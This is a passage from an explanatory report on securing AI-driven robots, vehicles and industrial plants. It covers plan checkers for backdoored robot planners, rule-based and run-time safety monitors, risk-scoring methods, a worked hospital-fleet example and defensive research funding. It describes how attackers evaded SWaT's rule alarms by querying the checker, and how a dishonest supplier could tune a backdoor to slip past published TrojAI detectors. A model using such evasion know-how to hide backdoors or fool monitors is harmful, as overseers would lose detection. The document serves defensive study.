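PROTEA instead checks each step of a plan in turn. It comes from the team behind MuTRAP, the backdoor in a kitchen robot's planner, according to Patel (2026) in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) explain in *PROTEA* that the checker first removes objects that play no part in the plan. For each step, one call to a language model judges whether the step is harmful, and another updates a record of where everything is. This can reveal harm spread over several steps, such as putting medicine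 in a box and later throwing the box away.

PROTEA's step-by-step checking helped weaker models that had missed many harmful plans, but it made stronger ones overcautious. Some models raised an alarm when the robot merely approached a bin. With Grok-3-mini, judging whole plans caught 95.5% of the harmful ones, and 7% of the alarms were false. PROTEA caught 94.6%, but 31% of its alarms were false. A larger share of alarms would be false in a real home, where harmful plans are far rarer than in the test.

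Altaweel and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about PROTEA. They also made their harmful plans by inserting steps into harmless ones, so the results don't directly measure how well PROTEA catches plans from a backdoored model. All the models in these tests are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. Plan checkers cannot help with vision-language-action models, because these models don't write plans.

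### Alarms based on physics

A plant's alarm can use known relations between sensors, pumps and valves. Engineers wrote 23 such rules for SWaT. Under one rule, the inlet valve must be open within 12 seconds after the first tank's level falls to 500 millimetres. These rules don't depend on what a neural network has learned, so fooling the network doesn't by itself prevent an alarm.

Jia and colleagues first falsified readings to mislead only SWaT's neural anomaly detector. The rules caught 88% of these attacks. The researchers then also let the attacker check whether a given set of readings passed the rules. A search program used those answers to find pump and valve values that passed. The adapted attacks got past the rules and cut the neural detector's accuracy from 89% to 40%.

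In a working plant, each failed guess could raise an alarm, so this attacker would need a copy of the rule checker to practise on. The experiment altered recorded data and did not test whether the attacks could damage the plant. It still shows that the 88% figure measured how well the rules caught attackers who did not try to evade them.

Rules take little computing power to run, but engineers have to write them for each plant, and they cover only relations that somebody thought of. Detectors that learn or calculate normal behaviour cover more but raise more false alarms. Watermarking constantly reduces control performance.

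### Letting a simpler controller take over

Engineers use run-time assurance because nobody can prove a complex AI controller safe. The AI runs the machine, while a simple monitor keeps predicting whether a second controller could still prevent an accident if it took over now. The second controller takes over just before it would be too late to prevent one. Engineers can verify this controller because it does very little, such as braking in a straight line. The monitor works without identifying whether a patch, a sign or a backdoor caused the danger.

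For a car, the monitor can compare the distance to the nearest obstacle with the stopping distance

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. A car at 15 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 18.75 metres for the braking itself. A half-second delay adds 7.5 metres, for a total of 26.25 metres, and a full second brings the total to 33.75 metres. If the monitor assumes half a second but the real delay is a full second, the car will still be moving at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) when it reaches the obstacle.

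The monitor also makes the car slower in normal use. Where a parked van limits the view to 15 metres, a car with a half-second delay must slow to about 10.7 m/s (39 km/h) to be sure of stopping. If the designers add a larger margin for wet roads, the car will be slower still, and passengers or owners may want to switch the monitor off.

A safety layer can also correct a movement without stopping the machine. Taheri and colleagues describe one for vision-language-action models, called VLSA. It represents the robot's hand and each obstacle as simple rounded shapes, and changes the model's command only when the hand and an obstacle are about to collide.

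Tests of safety layers against attackers are scarce, so their benefit has to be calculated from stopping distances and similar physics. The known failures are clearer:

- The monitor may use the same sensor that the attacker has fooled. A monitor that relied on the spoofed lidar in the 60 km/h experiments, for example, could have acted too late.
- An intruder may change the safety layer itself, as the Triton attackers tried to do and as the attackers of American PLCs did when they disabled automatic shutdowns.
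- An attacker may want the machine to stop. A ghost wall that triggers the brakes turns the safety layer into part of the attack.

Most robot arms can lock their joints and hold still, so cutting power to the motors usually ends the danger. Exceptions include an arm that is pinning someone down or holding a heavy load over them. A drone falls if its motors stop, so its backup controller has to keep it flying and find somewhere to land on the remaining charge, perhaps while someone is jamming its satellite navigation. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup controller while the drone still has enough charge to reach a safe landing place.

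The safe response to an attack on a power grid is to keep the grid running on conventional controls and disconnect only the affected parts. Shutting down many power stations at once would cause the blackout the attacker wanted, because generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. These backup controls are much harder to verify than a car's brakes.

### Keeping networks apart

Separating networks prevents a break-in at the office, or in a robot's cloud account, from reaching the equipment. Firewalls can limit which computers connect to each other. A one-way gateway is stricter, because it sends a plant's readings out to a forecasting model and blocks everything coming back. Operators can still use the model's forecasts, but an attacker who takes over the model can't use it to open a valve.

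The evidence on network separation comes mainly from incidents, because researchers have not run the same attack on matched plants with and without it. Taking PLCs off the public internet would have closed the route that attackers used against American water utilities. But attackers can still reach systems that are meant to be separate, as happened with Stuxnet and on the private mobile network in Poland.

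Strict network separation also means that engineers must travel to the site for repairs they could otherwise do remotely. A small utility may find that too expensive and leave a remote connection open. Separation also doesn't stop attacks that use adversarial patches or altered signs, because these enter through the camera.

### Official advice and the evidence for it

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and their partners published guidance on AI in operational technology. Its four principles are to understand the risks of AI, use it in a plant only where the benefits justify the risks, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. Tests support some of the detailed advice much better than the rest.

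*Keeping language models out of safety decisions* has fairly good support. RoboGuard's failures show that a language model can write the wrong safety rule, and that a formal check will then enforce the rule without correcting it. Those tests involved robots and older models, so they don't give an error rate for a current model in a plant.

The advice to keep conventional automation or manual operation available is based on real incidents, such as the recoveries in Braham and at the smaller Polish heating plant. These incidents are better evidence than a laboratory test because they involve the people and equipment that would have to cope with an attack.

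The advice to keep retraining models on a plant's own readings has weaker support, because poisoning experiments on SWaT, a water treatment testbed, gave conflicting results about the danger. Until this is settled, a plant should keep an older copy of each model and compare it with the retrained one before switching.

Asking suppliers for a list of software components and a way to turn off AI features is sensible and cheap, but this advice is based on judgement rather than test results, as is much of the advice about keeping a human in the loop. The SWaT and WADI experiments tested software and did not measure whether an operator would reject a bad recommendation. A water company could test this by adding a few wrong recommendations to a simulated shift and counting how many its operators accept.

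## How to combine the evidence into a risk estimate

Suppose a hospital runs 50 delivery robots and can afford one security project next year. It could retrain the robots' perception model to resist misleading signs, or secure the cloud account that commands the fleet. Misleading signs have fooled language models in most laboratory trials, and a flaw in a cloud service once gave an amateur access to thousands of vacuum cleaners. To decide which project would prevent more harm, the hospital also needs to know how often people would try each attack, how often it would work in a real hospital, and how many robots a successful attack would affect.

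Several established methods help with such decisions. They start from different questions, and each leaves out something the hospital needs.

### Rating how hard an attack is

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, calls its method threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). As Breier and Hou (2026) describe it in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, the analyst first lists what an attacker could harm and rates the damage on four levels, from negligible to severe. The analyst then traces the possible attack routes and rates the feasibility of each, from very low to high. If several routes lead to the same harm, the standard suggests using the rating of the easiest one.

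A table combines damage and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. According to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), severe damage from a highly feasible attack scores 5. Moderate damage from a highly feasible attack scores 3, and so does severe damage from an attack of low feasibility.

The standard gives three example ways to rate feasibility, and they can disagree completely. One looks only at the attacker's position, so an attack over a network rates high and one that needs physical access rates very low. Another uses part of a formula for scoring software flaws,

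*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

where *V* stands for the attacker's position, *C* for the attack's complexity, *P* for the privileges it needs and *U* for any help it needs from a user. For physical access, *V* is 0.20 and *E* can't exceed 0.91, while everything up to 1.05 counts as very low. Both approaches therefore give physical attacks the lowest rating however badly the manufacturer protected the component. A misleading roadside sign fits none of the positions well, because the attacker neither touches the car nor joins its network. An analyst who called it "physical" would rate it very low without looking at a single test result.

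The third approach adds up points for the effort an attack requires. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, and 25 or more means very low feasibility. The table applies this approach to a sign aimed at a driverless taxi. The point values come from the standard, but the level chosen for each factor is illustrative.

| Factor | Attacker has to design the sign for a private model | A working sign is already public |
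|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 17 (up to six months) | 0 (up to a day) |
| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 0 (layman) |
| Knowledge of the vehicle | 3 (restricted) | 0 (public) |
| Window of opportunity | 1 (easy) | 1 (easy) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) |
| Total | 27, very low | 1, high |
| Risk value if the damage is severe | 2 | 5 |

Publication of the attack method alone raises the risk value from 2 to 5, although the taxi is the same. Breier and Hou found similar jumps for attacks on car electronics. One attack could receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on who the attacker was and whether somebody had already published the method. A manufacturer that never revisits its assessment will miss such a change. None of the five factors covers whether anyone wants to carry out the attack.

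### Security levels for plants

Industrial plants more often use IEC 62443, a family of standards for control systems. According to the part on risk assessment (International Society of Automation [ISA], 2020), there is "no simple recipe" because plants differ in their threats, weaknesses, consequences and tolerance for risk. The plant's owner divides the system into zones of equipment with similar risk, joined by communication routes called conduits, and sets a target security level for each.

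ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles* defines the levels by the kind of attacker they should keep out. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations, and level 2 against deliberate ones by people with simple means and generic skills. Level 3 protects against attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and skills specific to industrial control, and level 4 against attackers with the same means and skills but extended resources and high motivation. The standard distinguishes the target level from the level the equipment can provide and the level the site has achieved. A zone with a target of 3 and PLCs capable of 3 may achieve only 1 if someone left the default password in place, as happened at the smaller Polish heating plant.

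The best feature of these levels is that the owner has to name an attacker. But the line between levels 2 and 3 depends partly on industrial skill, and AI models have now supplied some of that skill in laboratory tests. An owner who chose level 2 on the assumption that ordinary criminals don't understand PLCs should reconsider. The levels also don't give a probability of attack, so an owner can't use them alone to compare the value of two repairs.

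### Starting from the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, developed a method that avoids the question of probability almost entirely. Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE) assumes that a skilled and determined attacker who targets a system ["can and will"]

 get into it, according to Idaho National Laboratory. The team therefore begins with the physical outcomes the owner could not accept, a step that Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Phase 1 4 Reference Document* (2023) calls consequence prioritisation. Later phases map the systems behind those outcomes, work out how an attacker could cause them, and design protections.

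At a waterworks, the worst outcome might be a dangerous dose of chlorine in the supply. If the dosing pump is too small to deliver that dose, it doesn't matter whether the attacker has a stolen password, a poisoned model or a misleading line in a maintenance log. This makes the method attractive for AI systems, because there is little evidence about how likely attacks on them are. The method is much less useful for frequent, small losses, such as the delays when people keep stopping robots for fun. The laboratory also describes the process as a considerable undertaking, which will put off most small utilities.

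| Method | Main question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434 | How feasible is the attack, and how bad is the damage? | Whether anyone wants to do it |
| IEC 62443 | What kind of attacker should this zone keep out? | How often such an attacker will try |
| CCE | Which physical outcomes are unacceptable? | Likelihood of entry, and small frequent losses |
| Vulnerability scores | How severe is this flaw in software? | The site, the attacker and usually physical harm |

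### Vulnerability scores and the robot version

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US National Vulnerability Database, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk," though people often treat it as one. The database's staff fill in only the base score, which describes the flaw itself. When a supplier withholds all details, they assume the worst and enter a 10, so the highest score can simply reflect a lack of public information.

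CVSS 4.0 added two safety fields for industrial and connected equipment, as Naraine reports in *FIRST Releases CVSS 4.0 Vuln Scoring Standard*. Both lie outside the base score. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* lists one among the values for adapting a score to a particular site, so each owner has to set it. The other, described in CERT/CC's *Safety*, has only two grades of harm, "negligible" and "present", so a broken leg and a dozen deaths would both count as "present".

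CVSS version 3.1, which researchers still use, has no safety field. *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (2026) uses it to rate a missing login in an AI-driven social robot. The paper's ratings work out to 6.5, or medium severity, and would give the same score for a robot heavy enough to break someone's arm.

*Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues, 2018) proposed a remedy, the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS). It adds points for danger to people or surroundings and raises the score of flaws that have been public for years. It also distinguishes a robot in an airport from one in a locked factory cell. CVSS gives attacks that need physical access a weight of 0.2 in both places, whereas RVSS gives them 0.62 in public areas, which roughly triples the part of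 the score that measures ease of attack.

| Flaw | CVSS 3.0 | RVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authorisation in toy and educational robots | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| Command injection in a telepresence robot | 8.8 | 10 |
| Memory error in an industrial robot arm | 10 | 10 |
| Fault in software shared by many robots | 0 | 5.9 |

The lower score for the toys makes sense, because they can do little damage and usually sit on a home network. The robot arm's flaw already scored 10, the maximum, so the danger to people couldn't raise it. Any scale with a maximum has this limit. RVSS also measures only severity, so a hospital would need to add its own estimates of how often attacks happen and how many robots share the flaw.

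### A fleet of 50 robots

The hospital can make those estimates explicit by multiplying them:

robots affected per year = *N* × *A* × *S* × *T* × *F* × *M*

*N* is the number of attempts a year, *A* is the chance that the attacker gets the necessary access, and *S* is the success rate in the laboratory. *T*, the transfer factor, is the share of that success that carries over to the field. *F* is the chance that the harm gets past the safety layer, and *M* is the number of robots affected by each successful attack.

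All the inputs below are illustrative, including the 0.87. That is roughly the rate at which signs misled GPT-4o in the small-car experiment, but these robots have different cameras, models and tasks.

| Input (all illustrative) | Misleading signs | Fleet-account flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year, *N* | 10 | 0.1 |
| Access, *A* | 1 | 0.5 |
| Laboratory success, *S* | 0.87 | 1 |
| Transfer to the field, *T* | 0.2 | 1 |
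| Harm gets past the safety layer, *F* | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Robots affected each time, *M* | 1 | 50 |
| **Robots affected per year** | **0.087** | **0.75** |

Anyone can walk into the corridor with a sign, so access is certain. The account is harder to get into, but an attacker who does can give orders directly. *F* is higher for the account because an intruder can choose harm that the safety layer doesn't cover, such as sending samples to the wrong ward.

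The sign attack works 87% of the time in the laboratory but affects a robot in fewer than 1% of attempts at the hospital. The hospital would expect one affected robot every 11 or 12 years. Attackers try to exploit the account flaw a hundredth as often, but it causes almost nine times the expected loss because one success reaches the whole fleet.

The transfer factor is the least certain input for signs. The table shows results for values from 0.02 to 0.5, first with the safety layers working as assumed and then with the layers giving no protection (*F* = 1 for both attacks).

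| Transfer factor | Signs | Account flaw | Signs, no safety credit | Account flaw, no safety credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0087 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.087 | 0.75 | 1.74 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 4.35 | 2.5 |

If the safety layers work as assumed, the account flaw remains the larger risk across the whole range, because even perfect transfer would raise the figure for signs only to 0.44. The hospital can therefore secure the account first without determining how well signs work in real corridors.

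That conclusion depends on a number nobody has measured. Breier and Hou propose that analysts assume a component won't resist an attack until they have evidence that it does. The recent robot experiments didn't test a separate safety layer, so an analyst who follows this rule strictly would use the two right-hand columns, where signs become the larger risk once the transfer factor exceeds about 0.29. Testing the robots' bumpers and scanners against a misled planner would improve this estimate far more than another laboratory measurement of the sign.

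The hospital should also compare how much each project would reduce the expected number of affected robots per year. Under the original inputs, a stronger login that prevented 80% of break-ins would reduce it by 0.6. Retraining that halved the success rate of sign attacks would reduce it by 0.04, probably at a higher cost.

### The weak inputs

*Attacker intent* is the hardest input to estimate, because a lack of past attacks is weak evidence of a low rate. If a site has had no attacks in *Y* years, the rate could still be as high as about 3/*Y* a year, at the 95% confidence level. Five years without an attempt on the fleet account are compatible with a rate of 0.6 attempts a year, six times the assumed figure. Attackers' intent also changes faster than equipment wears out, so a rate estimated in 2025 would have been of little use to American water utilities in July 2026. Securing the account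 would also raise *N* for the next easiest route.

Even effort is difficult to express as one number. In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) tried to measure it for machine-learning models in autonomous vehicles and got four values that an analyst has to interpret separately.

Multiplying the factors can give the wrong estimate when they depend on each other. The right value for *F* is the chance that the safety layer fails when the sign has worked, which may be much higher than its average failure rate. Suppose signs work best in a dim corridor where the robot's obstacle sensor also performs badly. If the safety layer fails there 25% of the time, the expected loss from signs rises from 0.087 to 0.435.

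The outcomes of repeated attempts can also depend on one another, as they did in the tests on production cars. A transfer factor of 0.2 might therefore mean a 20% chance that a given sign nearly always works on these robots and an 80% chance that it never does. Even a few supervised trials on the hospital's own robots would probably show which is true.

An average doesn't show *rare large losses*, such as those from a flaw that a whole fleet shares. The account flaw's average loss of 0.75 robots a year could mean a 1.5% chance each year of losing all 50, or a 5% chance of losing about 15. The first is more likely if the robots share software and settings. Over ten years, that would mean a 14% chance of a day when no robot works, which justifies spending more on prevention than the average alone would.

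Simulation helps with small errors in such estimates but not with large ones. *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (2025) scored three humanoid robots from public documents, then repeated the calculation 1,000 times, varying the inputs by up to 25% in either direction. In the hospital's case, the highest plausible transfer factor is 25 times the lowest, and running the calculation more times would not narrow that range.

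### What surveys and experts add

Surveys can provide a starting point for *N*, at least for plants. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 34% of the 696 practitioners in the SANS Institute's 2026 survey had an industrial cyber incident in the past year. *Manufacturers Investing in Security, but Not Resilient* (gHale, 2026) cites a Rockwell Automation survey in which 46% of organisations had a cyber incident. Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators* reports that 58% had attacks that affected operations. If incidents occur at random, these shares correspond to 0.42, 0.62 and 0.87 incidents per organisation a year. The choice of survey can therefore double the estimate, and none of the three counts attacks on AI models.

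The answers about recovery are more useful. SANS asked whether critical processes could keep running safely by hand, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Only 15% of respondents said they were fully capable, 34% said partially, and 40% didn't know. By contrast, every security executive in a separate SANS survey expected production to continue if the company's office systems were fully compromised. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, points out that the two groups answered different questions and that SANS doesn't say how many executives responded. An executive could correctly expect a few hours of manual operation at a plant that couldn't manage three days. Still, the 40% who didn't know weaken any assessment that counts on manual operation as a fallback.

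Forty-eight hours is also short compared with real outages. In 31% of ransomware incidents, the facility or system was down for 8 to 30 days, and in another 11% for one to three months. The average would be nearly six days even if each of these outages lasted the minimum for its range and all other incidents caused no downtime. Among all respondents, 27% thought they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 46% at organisations that test their plans every year and include control systems in them. These are forecasts, and Hinton cites a finding by the data-security company Cohesity that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned.

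Surveys can also reveal dependence on a single supplier or a few key people. 58% of SANS respondents said they would have to stop operating within a year if their main automation supplier disappeared tomorrow, and 68% said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk. An assessment that treats five plants as separate risks will be too optimistic if all five rely on the same supplier and the same engineer.

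Self-assessment has limits. *Visibility Key to Reducing Security Risk* (gHale, 2026) describes a Honeywell survey in which 88% of respondents called their industrial security programme mature, but only 21% had a complete list of their equipment. Without that list, an owner can't know how many machines share a flaw. Seven security vendors sponsored the SANS survey, and Rockwell, Honeywell and Claroty all sell security products, so the reported incident rates deserve more suspicion than respondents' admissions of what they don't know.

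Where no data exist, the hospital has to ask experts for estimates, preferably separately and as ranges. Suppose three engineers put the transfer factor for signs at 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5. Their average of 0.24 gives an expected 0.10 affected robots a year. The reasons for the disagreement matter more than the average, since the engineer who said 0.5 may know that the robots use a public model on which anyone can practise attacks.

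### Signs of a poor assessment

- It names no attacker, so nobody can estimate attempts or access.
- It copies a success rate from a paper. Ten attempts at 87% would give 8.7 affected robots a year, a hundred times the estimate above. Even comparing papers with each other takes work, and Tekeste and colleagues tried to put attack budgets and measures on a common basis before doing so.
- It ranks repairs by CVSS score alone, so a missing login on a toy can come before one on a robot that lifts patients.
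- It gives one figure with no range, and doesn't identify which input would reverse the decision.
- It ignores recovery. If the hospital can restore its fleet in a day, the account flaw costs an expected 0.75 robot-days a year. If every robot has to go back to the manufacturer for 20 days, the same flaw costs 15.

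## Who pays for defensive research

A hospital with 50 robots can justify paying for a stronger login to its fleet account, because it would bear most of the loss if someone stopped them all. Research into why misleading signs fool robots is harder for the hospital to justify, because it could cost more than the fleet and every other hospital and robot maker could use the results without paying.

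### Why companies may spend too little

A company's spending on security depends on how much of the damage it expects to pay for itself. Suppose a defence costs *c* and would prevent expected losses of *B*, of which the company would bear a share *s*. The defence is worth having if *B* is greater than *c*, but the company gains from it only if

*sB* > *c*.

If a robot maker could spend $2 million on defensive research to prevent $4 million of losses, but would bear only 30% of those losses itself, it would save $1.2 million and end up $800,000 worse off. The other 70% falls on outsiders, such as patients whose samples go missing or a visitor knocked over by a robot. They can't easily get together and pay the maker to do the research.

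Competitors also benefit from research they didn't fund. Suppose five companies build robots on the same public model, and a $2 million project would save each of them $600,000. Together they would save $3 million, but none would pay for the project alone, and each would rather wait for another to start.

Small utilities often can't pay even when they alone benefit. Many lack both money and security staff, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). A $20,000 project would cost about $12 per resident in Braham, Minnesota, and two cents per resident in a city of a million. In *Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale* (2026), Tisdale used the phrase "cyber poverty line" to explain to a House subcommittee why the threat affects small water systems most, and argued that federal programmes were failing rural systems.

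### When makers and insurers pay anyway

The calculation above leaves out several costs that can make *s* much larger. The Jeep takeover led to a large recall. Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. GM stopped funding the taxis a year later, after spending about $10 billion on them. The Cruise crash was an accident, but a taxi company can expect a crash caused by an attack to cost it just as much, so it has good reason to pay for its own defensive research.

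Insurers can also put pressure on manufacturers. For about a decade, Hyundai and Kia sold many cars in the United States without an immobiliser, an electronic lock that stops the engine from starting without the right key. Thefts rose sharply after videos showed how to steal the cars. In 2023, two large insurers stopped selling new policies for some models in some cities, and Hyundai and Kia offered free anti-theft software and agreed to a settlement worth about $200 million.

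This case supports both sides. The pressure worked, but only after thousands of thefts, and the missing part, an immobiliser, was cheap and well known. The same companies had fitted immobilisers all along in Canada, where the law had required them since 2007.

American car insurers jointly fund crash tests through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which shows that competitors can pool money for research when claims are frequent enough. They have far less reason to fund research on attacks on AI, which have produced hardly any recognised claims and can easily pass for ordinary accidents. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has also required its standalone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks, so insurers avoid some of the worst losses. Private research money is therefore most likely to go towards known weaknesses that cause frequent, visible losses, and least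 likely to cover backdoors that states are keeping for wartime.

### What government research has produced

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. It ran for about four years and paid several teams to develop defences against adversarial examples and ways to test them. Its most useful products were shared tools that anyone with a model can use, including Armory, software for running the same attacks against different defences, and additions to IBM's free library of attacks and defences. These tools made it easier to identify weak defences, but most of GARD's work involved models and datasets rather than commercial machines.

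IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI programme in 2019 to detect backdoors in AI models. According to Resilience Media (2026), researchers built large sets of models, some clean and some with hidden triggers, and outside teams had to work out which were which. The teams used two main approaches. In weight analysis, they looked for suspicious patterns in a model's internal numbers, and in trigger inversion, they searched for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. The programme also found "natural" Trojans, which are triggers that nobody planted. A buyer who detects a trigger may therefore have found a flaw in the training rather than a dishonest supplier.

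IARPA posted each round's results on a public leaderboard, along with links to the datasets and documentation. A robot maker that buys a model from a supplier faces the same problem as the outside teams, so it could start from these materials. However, the researchers who planted TrojAI's backdoors wanted a fair contest, and a dishonest supplier could test several backdoors against the published detectors and keep one they miss.

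DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), shifts the focus from AI models to the machines that use them. It aims to build an AI red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA says that researchers usually test attacks such as adversarial patches under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, and that nobody had practically demonstrated them "in operational settings". DARPA's programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said there was also no well-developed way to assess AI systems already in use. AFCEA reports that SABER should last about two years, in four stages, and spend three-quarters of that time building the team and its tools and carrying out assessments.

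Laboratory evidence most lacks this kind of research. But the results may not reach civilians. The notice reposted as DARPA's *Future Program* (2025) names the Defense Department and the wider US government as the future users, and the military has reason not to disclose which of its robots failed.

Civilian funding is spread more thinly. The US Energy Department has paid for projects that join universities, national laboratories and individual utilities, according to Communications of the ACM. Frank Cilluffo, who directs one of the funded centres, stressed acting locally as well as thinking nationally, which makes sense because equipment differs so much from plant to plant. The European Union's 2025 call for cybersecurity research under Horizon Europe offered about €90 million, including money for generative AI in security tools. The UK's AI Security Institute opened a £5 million Challenge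 Fund the same year, with grants of up to £200,000. A grant that size could buy a few humanoid robots and pay a researcher for a couple of years, but it would cover little track testing with production cars.

### Prizes and bounties

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge offered $29.5 million in prizes over two years for programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' programs found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average. DARPA required the finalists to release their programs as open source, so a robot maker that relies on open-source code can use them.

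A prize works best when judges can score the result. When organisers plant the flaws, judges know exactly which ones a program missed. They can't score a defence against misleading signs this way, because its weaknesses depend on signs that nobody has designed yet. Organisers could instead let some teams submit defences and pay others to break them.

Prizes also leave the losers to cover their own costs. DARPA reduced this problem by giving seven small companies $1 million each to take part. Bounties provide no money up front, which is one reason expensive robots may go unexamined.

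### Help from AI and security companies

In October 2026, Anthropic launched its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which gives its AI models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that protect industrial systems. The 11 founding partners include Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Rockwell Automation, which makes many of the controllers that attackers disrupted in 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that Anthropic is starting with a small group of providers to learn which methods are practical, and has also offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states.

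Sabin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that Anthropic did not specify who will pay for the programme's computing or whether partners will get the models free. It is also unclear how partners will test and install repairs without disrupting a utility's service. This is likely to be the main difficulty, because a water company that can't safely update a controller gains little from learning about more of the controller's faults. Anthropic (2026) concedes that its earlier Project Glasswing uncovered many flaws but did not reduce the risk enough.

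Anthropic also offers free scans of open-source software. Nobody at the company reviews the reports before they go out, which gets findings to the software's volunteer maintainers sooner but leaves those volunteers to check the reports without pay.

OpenAI announced a similar effort, Daybreak for America, in September. It gives water systems, electricity providers and local governments access to models, and includes a pilot to train state and local defenders to use them, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Both developers have a commercial interest in utilities getting used to their models. But these models can also lower the cost of an attack, so one can reasonably argue that the developers should pay for some of the defence.

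The Community Cyber Resilience Foundation, also launched in October, offers something more basic. Accenture, Dragos and SANS Institute (2026) are committing about $10 million in funding and services to provide up to 500 small water, electricity and gas utilities with free monitoring software, hardware, installation and training. That comes to

$10,000,000 / 500 = $20,000 per utility.

The founders set the limit at $100 million in annual revenue and estimate that more than 50,000 utilities under that limit may need support. The first phase can reach about 1% of them. Helping them all at the same cost per utility would take about $1 billion.

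Part of the $10 million is the founders' own services, so its value depends on how they price them. Dragos supplies the software, and CyberScoop reports that Accenture has agreed to buy a majority stake in Dragos for $3.25 billion. Some of the 500 utilities may later become paying customers. A town with no monitoring can still reasonably accept the offer, but it should ask what the software will cost when the free period ends.

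| Route | Money | Duration | Output | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | Contracts with several teams | About four years | Testing software, attacks and defences | Anyone |
| TrojAI | Contracts with several teams | Several years from 2019 | Test models, backdoor detectors | Anyone |
| SABER | Contracts | About two years | AI red team and its tools | US government |
| AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5 million in prizes | Two years | Programs that find and repair flaws | Anyone |
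| Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 | About $1 million in rewards | A few days | 76 flaws | Makers, then owners |
| Anthropic's programme | Not stated | No end date | Models, engineers, threat research | Partners and their customers |
| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation | About $10 million, partly in services | No end date for first phase | Monitoring, hardware, training | Up to 500 US utilities |

Only GARD, TrojAI and SABER directly study attacks on AI. The others mostly find or repair ordinary flaws, though some use AI to do it.

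### Laws that move the cost to makers

A government can also increase *s* by law, so that makers pay for security before they sell the machine. Makers will pass some of the cost on to buyers, which is fairer than leaving it with the people the machine might hurt. Three sets of rules matter most in Europe.

| Rules | Machines covered | Main security duties | Dates in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Cars, vans, lorries and buses | Certified security management, risk assessment that includes suppliers, monitoring for attacks | New vehicle types since July 2022, all new vehicles since July 2024 |
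| Machinery Regulation | Industrial robots and other machinery | Control systems that withstand foreseeable malicious interference | From 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Most other connected products, including PLCs and robot vacuums | Secure design, free security updates, reporting of exploited flaws | Reporting since 11 September 2026, other main duties from 11 December 2027 |

Under Regulation 155, a vehicle can't be approved until an authority has certified the manufacturer's process for managing security risks. The manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles after selling them and report to the authority at least once a year. The regulation doesn't set a pass mark for recognising a stop sign with stickers on it. The United States hasn't adopted the regulation.

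The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring the safety-layer tests that researchers have skipped. A maker has to show that foreseeable attempts by outsiders to interfere with the control system won't create a hazard. An independent body also has to assess any safety function that relies on machine learning whose behaviour keeps changing. Whether this leads to realistic tests will depend on how strictly these bodies interpret "foreseeable". Printed patches have been in the scientific literature for years, so a maker would struggle to argue that they were unforeseeable.

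The Cyber Resilience Act would change how makers handle flaws like the one in Shark vacuums. It covers cloud services that a product needs in order to work, and it requires makers to repair flaws without delay. Makers must support a product for at least five years unless people normally use it for less time, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A maker that learns somebody is exploiting a flaw must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours. That deadline wouldn't have applied to the Shark flaw, because there was no evidence that criminals had used it, so the duty to repair matters more here.

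The act's implications for attacks on AI are less clear. Its definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include a perception model that a sticker can fool. But a manufacturer could argue that all such models have this weakness and that no complete fix exists. Regulators would then need independent research to decide how much robustness is enough. So these laws don't remove the need for public funding, though they should reduce the amount of ordinary security work it has to cover.

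They also do little for old equipment. Makers must report exploited flaws in products they sold before the act took full effect, but the secure-design requirements don't apply to those products. A controller that a waterworks installed in 2010 may stay in service for years with whatever protection it came with.

### Texas and the 18 recommendations

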